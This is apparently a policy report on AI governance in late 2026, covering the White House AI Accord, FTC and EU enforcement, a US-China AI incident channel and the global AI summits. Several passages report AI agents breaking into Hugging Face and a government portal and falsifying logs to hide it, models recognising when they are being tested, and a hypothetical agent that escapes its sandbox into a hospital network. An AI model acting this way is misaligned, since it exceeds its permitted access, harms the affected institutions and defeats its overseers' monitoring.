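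Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the meetings could raise antitrust concerns, since private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination on pacing. Trump's signature would not protect the companies, because the Accord is not a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act.

A company that breaks the Accord faces no penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding".

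### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. In the first days after the announcement, nothing the administration had published gave the group a role in enforcing the Accord, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted.

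Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the charter leaves industry mainly responsible for managing AI risks. The Force reviews how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government, and recommends improvements that need no new legal powers. Its members include the vice president and the secretaries of defence and the Treasury, and Condoleezza Rice, a former Secretary of State, takes part from outside government. The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, though the administration can extend its work or move it to an agency.

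*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started the 120 days. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. In the week of the October meeting, the Force's leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

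The members divided up the work at the October meeting. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, took charge of a working group on the Accord. Michael is to design a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and ways around a model's safeguards. Kupor's committee covers critical infrastructure and Ferguson's covers law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. David Sacks will lead the president's science advisers in studying cybersecurity, biosecurity and control over models. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

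On 3 December members of the Force met representatives of all six signatories and set the first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement:

- **By 31 December 2026:** each company forms its internal team and hires an external auditor. It also announces how it will introduce controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
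- **By 31 January 2027:** each company has minimum internal standards for its controls. The companies also "will aim to" have their independent board committees meet to review compliance with the Accord.

These dates make the Accord much easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But an auditor could start work a month before the company has to settle the standards for the audit. The White House also did not announce that the companies would publish the auditors' reports or send them to the government.

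### How a public promise can become enforceable

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, which gives the government a way to enforce promises that companies made voluntarily. Under a 1983 FTC policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

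The agency has often applied this rule to privacy. It accused Facebook, now Meta, of breaking promises about users' data, and the company accepted an order in 2012 to change its practices. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC also took action against American companies that falsely claimed to follow the Privacy Shield, a set of principles for handling Europeans' data. No law required companies to join the Privacy Shield, but if they told customers they had joined, the claim had to be true.

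Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* explains that the same reasoning could apply to the Accord. The signatories declared that the controls and audits would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, so a company would find it hard to argue later that customers did not care about these measures.

The FTC would have a strong case against a signatory that told its business customers an independent auditor had examined its controls when it had not hired one. If the company had hired an auditor but shown it very little, the case would be harder, because the Accord does not specify what an auditor must see. Officials would also struggle to prove that controls were not "robust". The case would be weaker still against a company that had openly withdrawn from the Accord, since customers could no longer believe that it was keeping the promise.

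The penalty for a first deception is also usually small. The FTC typically orders the company to stop and can seek fines if the company disobeys, as Facebook did. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the agency's easiest way to get refunds for customers.

The FTC would decide whether to sue, and its chairman, Ferguson, also helps run the president's task force. Customers cannot sue under the FTC Act, but state attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer protection laws. Because they do not answer to the president, they may be a more serious threat to a company that breaks its commitments while on good terms with the White House.

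### The FTC's investigation

The FTC was already investigating the companies when they signed. An official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September, and Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. If Axios is right, neither that disclosure nor the Accord could have prompted the inquiry.

Ferguson is examining possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers at several leading AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The law firm expects him to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. He can do so under the FTC's existing powers, so the investigation could reveal far more about the companies' safety practices than the Accord requires them to share.

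A practice can be unfair even if nobody lied about it. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. An AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers might meet that test. Training a more capable model very quickly probably would not, unless the FTC could connect the speed to a likely injury.

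Ferguson had already criticised the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. His investigation gives each company a reason to be careful individually, but it doesn't give them any more freedom to coordinate.

### The critics and the administration's reply

Many critics object to trusting the companies at all. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, pointed to the recent hacking incidents and warned that their effects would get worse as models improved. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, an internet research centre at Harvard, wanted strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers, because the public bears the consequences when companies take risks. Both spoke to AP for *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

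President Biden tried a similar approach in 2023, when he obtained voluntary safety commitments from fifteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The commitments included outside testing before major releases. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against any of the companies for breaking them, which suggests that enforcing such commitments through deception law is harder than it sounds.

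The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is much more favourable. It likes the Accord because companies can choose their auditors without government licensing, and because an auditor might find a weakness before anyone is hurt. It objects that the Accord leaves companies unsure when and how the government will intervene, which is a reasonable complaint after Commerce's order against Anthropic in June.

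Kupor gave the administration's main reply in an interview on 12 October. He said that companies must test their products before release, existing product liability laws apply to them, and the government was "not just going to sit around and wait" for their assurances. He said auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check compliance. He also argued that slowing down would not stop foreign adversaries, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

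Kupor's point about adversaries is an argument against a pause, but not against mandatory audits, which need not slow a company much. His point about checking compliance is more promising, but the Accord gives officials no right to see an audit, so they would need a company's consent, a subpoena or a new statute. Product liability mostly helps after someone has been harmed, and it is poorly suited to dangers such as a model escaping its developer's control.

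The signatories accepted that Congress might later turn their promises into law. Zuckerberg called the Accord a start, and Amodei said on the day that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion".

### How the EU wrote its code

Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, to encourage and facilitate codes of practice for general-purpose AI models. The office may invite all developers of these models to help draft the codes, and other groups may support the work. The codes were due by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code was ready by August, the Commission could write common rules itself, which gave developers a good reason to take part.

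Nearly 1,000 people and organisations joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, and the Commission later counted more than 1,000 participants. They included developers, smaller businesses, copyright holders, academics and civil society groups. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired four working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts and collected comments on each. The chairs also held separate workshops with the developers, and some campaigners complained that this gave the companies too much influence.

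The US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to oppose the code, Bloomberg reported at the time. The experts finished the code on 10 July, ten weeks late, and the Commission and the member states approved it as adequate on 1 August.

The code has a chapter on transparency, a chapter on copyright and a chapter on safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers assess four dangers:

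- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Signatories to the EU code send the AI Office a safety framework, and a report on each model by the time they release it. They normally bring in independent evaluators, and they must report serious incidents, within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

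The code's most important promise for pacing is that a company will continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Several companies had made a similar promise at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Under the code, each company defines in advance which risks it considers acceptable. The code could therefore lead one company to stop work on a dangerous model, but it doesn't coordinate a slowdown among all of them.

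### Who signed, and what they gained

About two dozen companies had signed the code by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. No major Chinese developer had signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

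Meta refused to sign the European code and then drafted the American one. Microsoft and Amazon signed the European code but did not draft the American one. Meta's choice is consistent with a preference for commitments that no regulator enforces, although the company may also have objected specifically to the European copyright rules.

Developers have had to obey the Act's rules for new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, whether or not they signed the code. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies. Meta, which did not sign, has to show this another way, and the Commission has warned that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. The AI Office promised to be patient during the first year with signatories that were still working in good faith to carry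 out their commitments.

### What the Commission can enforce

That first year had no fines. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it can now:

1. demand documents and information from a developer
2. evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the developer's systems or to the source code
3. require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a systemic risk, and restrict the model's availability in the EU or have the developer withdraw it
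4. fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

A company with worldwide sales of €100 billion could therefore face a fine of €3 billion. The Commission would impose the fine for a breach of the Act, not of the code itself, but a signatory that ignored the code would lose its easiest way to prove it had obeyed the Act.

The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with a developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. This turns a promise into a duty more directly than the FTC can, because the Commission does not have to show that anyone was deceived.

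Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow a reply. The developer can then challenge any fine in the EU's courts. A contested case could hardly have finished by early December. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### The two compared

| | White House Accord | EU code of practice |
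|---|---|---|
| Mandate | None; the president invited the companies | Article 56 of the AI Act |
| Participants | Six US companies signed a text that Meta had drafted | Over 1,000 took part in the drafting; about two dozen companies signed at first |
| Content | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee and regular meetings | Transparency and copyright; for the most powerful models, risk assessment, outside evaluation and incident reports |
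| Checking | An auditor that each company chooses; a White House working group follows progress | The AI Office receives reports, and can demand information and test models |
| Penalty | None in the Accord; possible FTC or state action for deception | None for leaving the code; fines or withdrawal of a model for breaking the Act |
| Reach beyond the home jurisdiction | Only what the six companies choose to apply abroad | Any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based |

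Suppose a company that signed both texts released a new model in March 2027 without any outside evaluation. Clayton's working group could complain, and the FTC could sue if the company had misled its customers. In Brussels, the AI Office could ask the company why, since the code allows some exceptions, and then test the model itself. If the office found a serious danger, the Commission could have the model withdrawn throughout the EU, though American customers could still use it.

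The Commission has less power over a company that uses its best model only internally. According to the Act's preamble, its rules should not apply to a model that its developer uses purely internally, if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer that plans to sell the model in Europe has to assess its risks during development, but one that only wants the model to help its researchers build the next one could argue that the European rules do not yet apply. The Accord does cover models in training, wherever the company intends to use them, but Washington has no penalty for a signatory that fails to monitor them.

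## The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The White House Accord binds only the six companies that signed it, and the EU can enforce its rules only against developers that offer models in Europe. An international effort to pace AI development would also need China, whose companies are the American developers' main competitors. By early December 2026 the US and Chinese governments had opened a dialogue on AI and agreed in principle to warn each other about dangerous incidents, but they had not agreed on any limit to development.

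### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The only session before Biden left office took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their technology industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

The two presidents reached one specific understanding, affirming in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. The United States conceded little, because its policy had required human control since 2022, and neither government offered a way to verify the other's compliance.

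Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. The clearest results concerned trade, including a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts, and the trade negotiators soon took charge of AI as well. In Manhattan on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that he kept chip export controls out of the proposal. China's Commerce Ministry then announced that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had held a "first" dialogue on AI within the trade talks, according to 每日经济新闻's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The word "first" apparently excludes the two countries' earlier AI talks in Geneva.

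Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington on 25 September, at the end of Xi's three-day visit. They agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected officials to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in command of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also said the two countries' interests would not always coincide. Comparing test methods could be awkward because the US government's new cyber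 benchmark is classified. American officials could describe how they organise a test without revealing its questions, but Chinese testers would learn much less from that.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American AI chips in data centres abroad. Existing controls limited direct sales to China, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. China threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels* reports that on the day of the meeting, China's Commerce Ministry said it "firmly opposes" recent US restrictions, but did not name the chip rule.

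China could have retaliated by withholding minerals. Its suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was to expire later in November. But Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, argued that Chinese negotiators should not reimpose controls on rare earths, because this would wreck the trade truce. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that the Treasury had helped to draft the latest chip restrictions. This meant that Bessent led the American side of the AI dialogue while his department worked to limit China's computing power.

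The leaders met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

### How the American and Chinese accounts differ

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
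|---|---|---|
| Name, September | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI" incidents, without a definition | For AI incidents, without a definition |
| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
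| Military use, November | People must take part in military decisions | AI must remain under human control |

The US and Chinese accounts from September match closely. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's eight-point summary, described by Mint, both cover the dialogue and the channel. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. This difference is harmless for now because US law defines "super intelligence" and "AI" in the same way. If Congress narrowed the definition of super intelligence, American officials might decide that an incident with an ordinary AI system did not require a notice, while Chinese officials expected one.

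The Shenzhen accounts differ more seriously. No written statement from the talks mentions the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only Xi's remark that the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes it. Xi may have accepted the specific promise Bessent described, or made a general remark that Bessent interpreted generously.

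Bessent's account was also inconsistent. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version is broader and could require a person to approve each shot by an automated air-defence system. The second might allow a commander to approve an operation in the morning and let software select targets all day. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the administration has not explained which it means. Neither government has said how it would check the other's compliance. The Lima statement covered far fewer decisions, but there is much less doubt that China agreed to it.

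### The November round and the legal form

It is unclear whether the next session took place. The two sides had confirmed a date of 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, published in Taiwan on 21 November. A column published three days before the session was due still described it as planned. Neither government appears to have announced a meeting or a result by early December. Officials could have met without announcing it, since the Chinese ministry confirmed the September session only after it was over.

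The Chinese side had wanted to settle details that the negotiators had no time for in September. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed China's aims in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two countries would agree on how to classify and grade risks, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested that the talks take up a more ambitious subject, what developers must do before they release a system. This would shift the talks from warnings after an accident towards rules that might prevent one.

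The September arrangement is a political commitment that binds neither government under international law, though the State Department probably has to report it to Congress. Trump convened the Chinese government much as he convened the chief executives in September, and doing so gave him no new power over American companies.

The arrangement contains no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. It also does not cap computing power or create a right to inspect laboratories. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", so the administration probably did not intend to add such limits later.

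### How an incident channel would work

The governments would first have to decide which events trigger a notice. The American proposal in September covered AI incidents that amount to national security threats, a phrase that leaves most cases open. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, reports that Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify.

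Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Similar incidents have already happened. Besides the July breach of Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health data.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would have the channel also cover deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel is much better suited to accidents, because a government that has ordered a covert attack will not announce it. A government might, however, use the channel to deny responsibility for somebody else's attack.

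Because intrusions are common, officials also need a threshold for reporting them. Kyle Chan, also at Brookings, expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that do serious physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. A high threshold would keep notices rare enough for people to take them seriously. But it would not cover an agent that entered a power company's network and did no damage, and the company's government might discover the intrusion and suspect preparations for war. The two sides could instead grade incidents by severity, with technicians exchanging notices about minor intrusions and ministers hearing about serious ones. Sisson thinks both countries' leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

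All of this depends on officials knowing about the incident. Triolo says both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal requirement of this kind. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, which is too slow for an intrusion that looks like an attack. Emil Michael's warning system for the Super Intelligence Force could fill part of the gap if companies cooperated. Chinese rules require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but they mainly concern attacks on an operator's own network and do not clearly cover a developer whose agent breaks into someone else's.

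A company may not know what its agents have done, either. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Even a law requiring a report within an hour of discovery would have produced a warning a week after the attack ended. Models with downloadable weights are even harder to monitor, because anyone can run one and the developer normally won't see what it does.

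The channel would need technical staff, whom Triolo would place in existing AI safety bodies or new regulators. CAISI understands frontier models, but it was set up to test them, not to handle emergencies at any hour. Several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI, so the Chinese government would have to choose one to respond. Bessent and He Lifeng are too senior and too busy to receive initial reports of incidents such as a suspicious login, so their staff would need permission to contact the other side without waiting for them.

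The government sending a notice has to show that the intrusion was accidental, not just apologize for it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not carrying out a deliberate attack. The sender could disclose when the agent entered, the addresses from which it connected, the accounts it used and whether its developer had stopped it. The other government could compare those details with its own records without needing the model's weights or an explanation of how the company trained it.

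Those details could still be dangerous, because a description of how an agent entered one network may help someone enter another. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful during periods of tension, but that how long it lasts depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. They could restrict notices to emergency staff and tell the maker of the vulnerable software first, so it could fix the flaw. But neither side could be sure that the other's intelligence services weren't reading the notices. American companies would probably tell their own government less if they expected every detail to reach China.

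### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is testing an agent that writes and runs its own programs. One night the agent gets out of its test environment and breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu. The hospital loses access to patient records and has to send ambulances elsewhere. With a working channel, the response might go like this:

1. The hospital reports an intrusion from American internet addresses to the Chinese authorities. They ask their American counterparts through the channel whether they know anything about it.
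2. The American duty officers contact the main developers. One company finds the agent, shuts it down and confirms that it entered the hospital's network.
3. The officers decide that a hospital turning away patients meets the threshold for serious harm. They inform the White House but do not wait for its permission to reply.
4. They send the time of the intrusion, the addresses and the accounts involved. Chinese technicians compare these with the hospital's records.
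5. The company helps the hospital to remove whatever the agent left behind, and the software's maker repairs the flaw.

Each step could go wrong. The company might take a week to recognise the agent's activity, as OpenAI did in July. If American officials answered on the first night that no American company was involved, they would be honestly mistaken, and Chinese officials would later have good reason to think they had lied. The staff would need to be able to say they did not know yet.

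The records might also be misleading. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so Chinese technicians could find evidence that contradicted an accurate American notice.

The threat of prosecution could also discourage companies from reporting incidents. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into the computer systems of a hospital in Ohio, the company might fear that anything it told its government would end up in an American criminal case. The two governments could agree not to use notices as evidence, but prosecutors might resist if patients had died.

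### The 1963 hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when some diplomatic messages took hours to arrive. In June 1963 they agreed to connect Washington and Moscow with a direct line. It carried teleprinter text rather than speech, so each side could write in its own language and the other could translate carefully before replying.

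The line proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft to investigate and used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership why. The Soviets could otherwise have mistaken the flight for American intervention in the war. A notice about a runaway AI agent would be meant to prevent a similar misunderstanding.

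The US-Soviet hotline did not ensure that either side told the truth. When President Jimmy Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops. The hotline also did nothing to prevent incidents.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 did more to prevent incidents. American and Soviet warships had followed each other closely and sometimes collided, including twice in two days in the Sea of Japan in 1967. Under the agreement, commanders could not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. They had to signal their intentions and give advance notice of exercises that might endanger ships or aircraft. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to discuss complaints.

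Dangerous encounters became less common but did not end. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or where it could sail, and the navies kept meeting through the worst years of the early 1980s. The meetings lasted partly because naval officers ran them with little publicity and both navies wanted to avoid losing ships by accident.

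An AI channel modelled on the hotline would carry warnings and denials, while one modelled on the naval agreement would also include rules of conduct. For example, each country could require developers to test hacking agents only in environments without internet access, and officials could review violations every year. But the admirals commanded the ships they were making promises about, whereas the US government would have to persuade private companies to follow the rules or get a law passed to compel them. Unlike the September arrangement, both Cold War agreements were also binding, although neither went to the Senate.

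### How much the relationship allows

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the Washington summit may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. He thinks the United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still sees dialogue as a way for both governments to understand the risks and build some confidence.

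Chan is also doubtful about anything larger, and considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But he thinks Trump is freer to approve talks because he is confident in the American lead. If Chan is right, a Chinese model that overtook the American ones could put even the present arrangement at risk.

The reply to McGuire is that a narrow channel does not require good relations. The Soviet example supports this, and a more recent Chinese example partly supports it. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, just after the new chip rule, to review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air. They agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

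But China has interrupted military contacts before. It cancelled these maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The Chinese government has sometimes treated talks as a favour it can withdraw, and has withdrawn them when a channel would have been most useful.

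The AI channel is especially vulnerable to such interruptions because it is part of the trade talks. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and a dispute over chips or minerals could end it sooner. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that reduce the need for presidents to intervene in every dispute. For AI, that would mean naming the two offices, giving them a written definition of an incident and testing the line before anyone needs it. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could approve these steps without asking either country to slow its AI development.

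## AI summits, the network of testing institutes and the United Nations

Since 2023, groups much larger than the US-China dialogue have discussed advanced AI at a series of summits, through a network of official testing institutes and at the United Nations. None of these can give orders to companies. They matter for pacing mainly if they help governments agree on binding rules later, but some critics fear that governments hold meetings instead of making rules.

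### The summits from Bletchley to Geneva

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both endorsed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate on research but did not accept any limits. On the second day, several leading developers and a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed that officials should help test new models before release.

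| Summit | Main text | Who endorsed it | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No major AI power |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration; ministers' statement | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | China, from both |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | The US and the UK |
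| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 86 countries and two organisations at first, including the US, China and the UK | No major AI power |

The promise most relevant to pacing came from the ministers in Seoul, who agreed to develop proposals for common risk thresholds before the next summit. A threshold might specify how much help a model could give someone building a biological weapon before its developer had to add safeguards or stop. But the French hosts of the next summit gave more attention to investment, jobs and the environment, and the Paris statement set no thresholds.

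The United States and Britain, which both refused to sign in Paris, had nearly opposite complaints. US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation and said the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The British government thought the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

Both signed in New Delhi a year later. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) describes a declaration with seven pillars, including wider access to AI resources, economic growth, and secure and trusted systems. *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (Council of the EU, 2026), a revised draft, opens with the principle that all of humanity should share AI's benefits. *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (Daily Sabah, 2026) reports that the final version contained no concrete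 commitments but listed voluntary initiatives, such as pooling research capabilities. Three more countries joined after the summit.

MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) treats the US signature on the New Delhi Declaration as a sign of a global shift towards voluntary safety measures. A simpler explanation is that the US signed because the declaration required nothing of it. Michael Kratsios told the India AI Impact Summit that the Trump administration totally rejected global governance of AI. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) found the summit much stronger on investment than on binding commitments, which disappointed people who had hoped middle powers would gain more influence over AI.

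Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. Switzerland's priorities are prosperity for all and the safe, responsible use of AI, and it also wants stable processes for international dialogue. The summits need such processes because each host has set its own agenda, and nobody was responsible for finishing in Paris what ministers had promised in Seoul.

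### What companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments also obtained the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from sixteen companies in Seoul. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all signed, as did China's Zhipu AI. Four more companies joined later, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. Each promised to:

- assess the severe risks of its models, including before and during training
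- set thresholds above which it would consider those risks intolerable
- explain how it would keep the risks below the thresholds, and not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not
- publish a safety framework on these points before the Paris summit

By METR's count, twelve of the twenty signers had published frameworks by March 2025. Its list did not include Mistral or any of the three Chinese developers. xAI published only a draft in time for the Paris summit. It promised a final version within three months but published it after six.

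Google, which had published a framework, made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but released its first safety documentation for the model weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google denied this. The dispute was hard to settle because the commitments do not state how soon a company must publish its test results, and no official had the job of deciding whether Google had complied.

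Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The provision still weakens the promise, because pacing depends on companies keeping their standards under competitive pressure, and a company in that position could lower its own.

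Checking whether a company has published a document is easy, and most signers did publish one. The promise not to develop a dangerous model is much harder to check because each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. Governments asked for less in New Delhi, where leading developers made new voluntary commitments that could not stop a training run. They agreed to share statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

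### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley participants asked Yoshua Bengio to lead an assessment of the evidence on advanced AI. He published an interim version for Seoul, the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to each full edition, with an advisory panel from some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. China took part. The US government backed the first edition but reportedly declined to back the second.

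The report makes no policy recommendations, which makes it easier for governments with different policies to support, but some of its findings have clear consequences for policy. The 2026 edition warned that models had become better at detecting when they were being tested, so a model might behave well in a test and badly after release. An agreement between governments to halt development whenever a model failed a test would therefore require tests that the model could not recognise.

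### The network of government testing institutes

The United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024 and became its first chair. The network's initial subjects were the risks of AI-generated content, testing foundation models and risk assessments for advanced systems, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). China is not among its ten members, which are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

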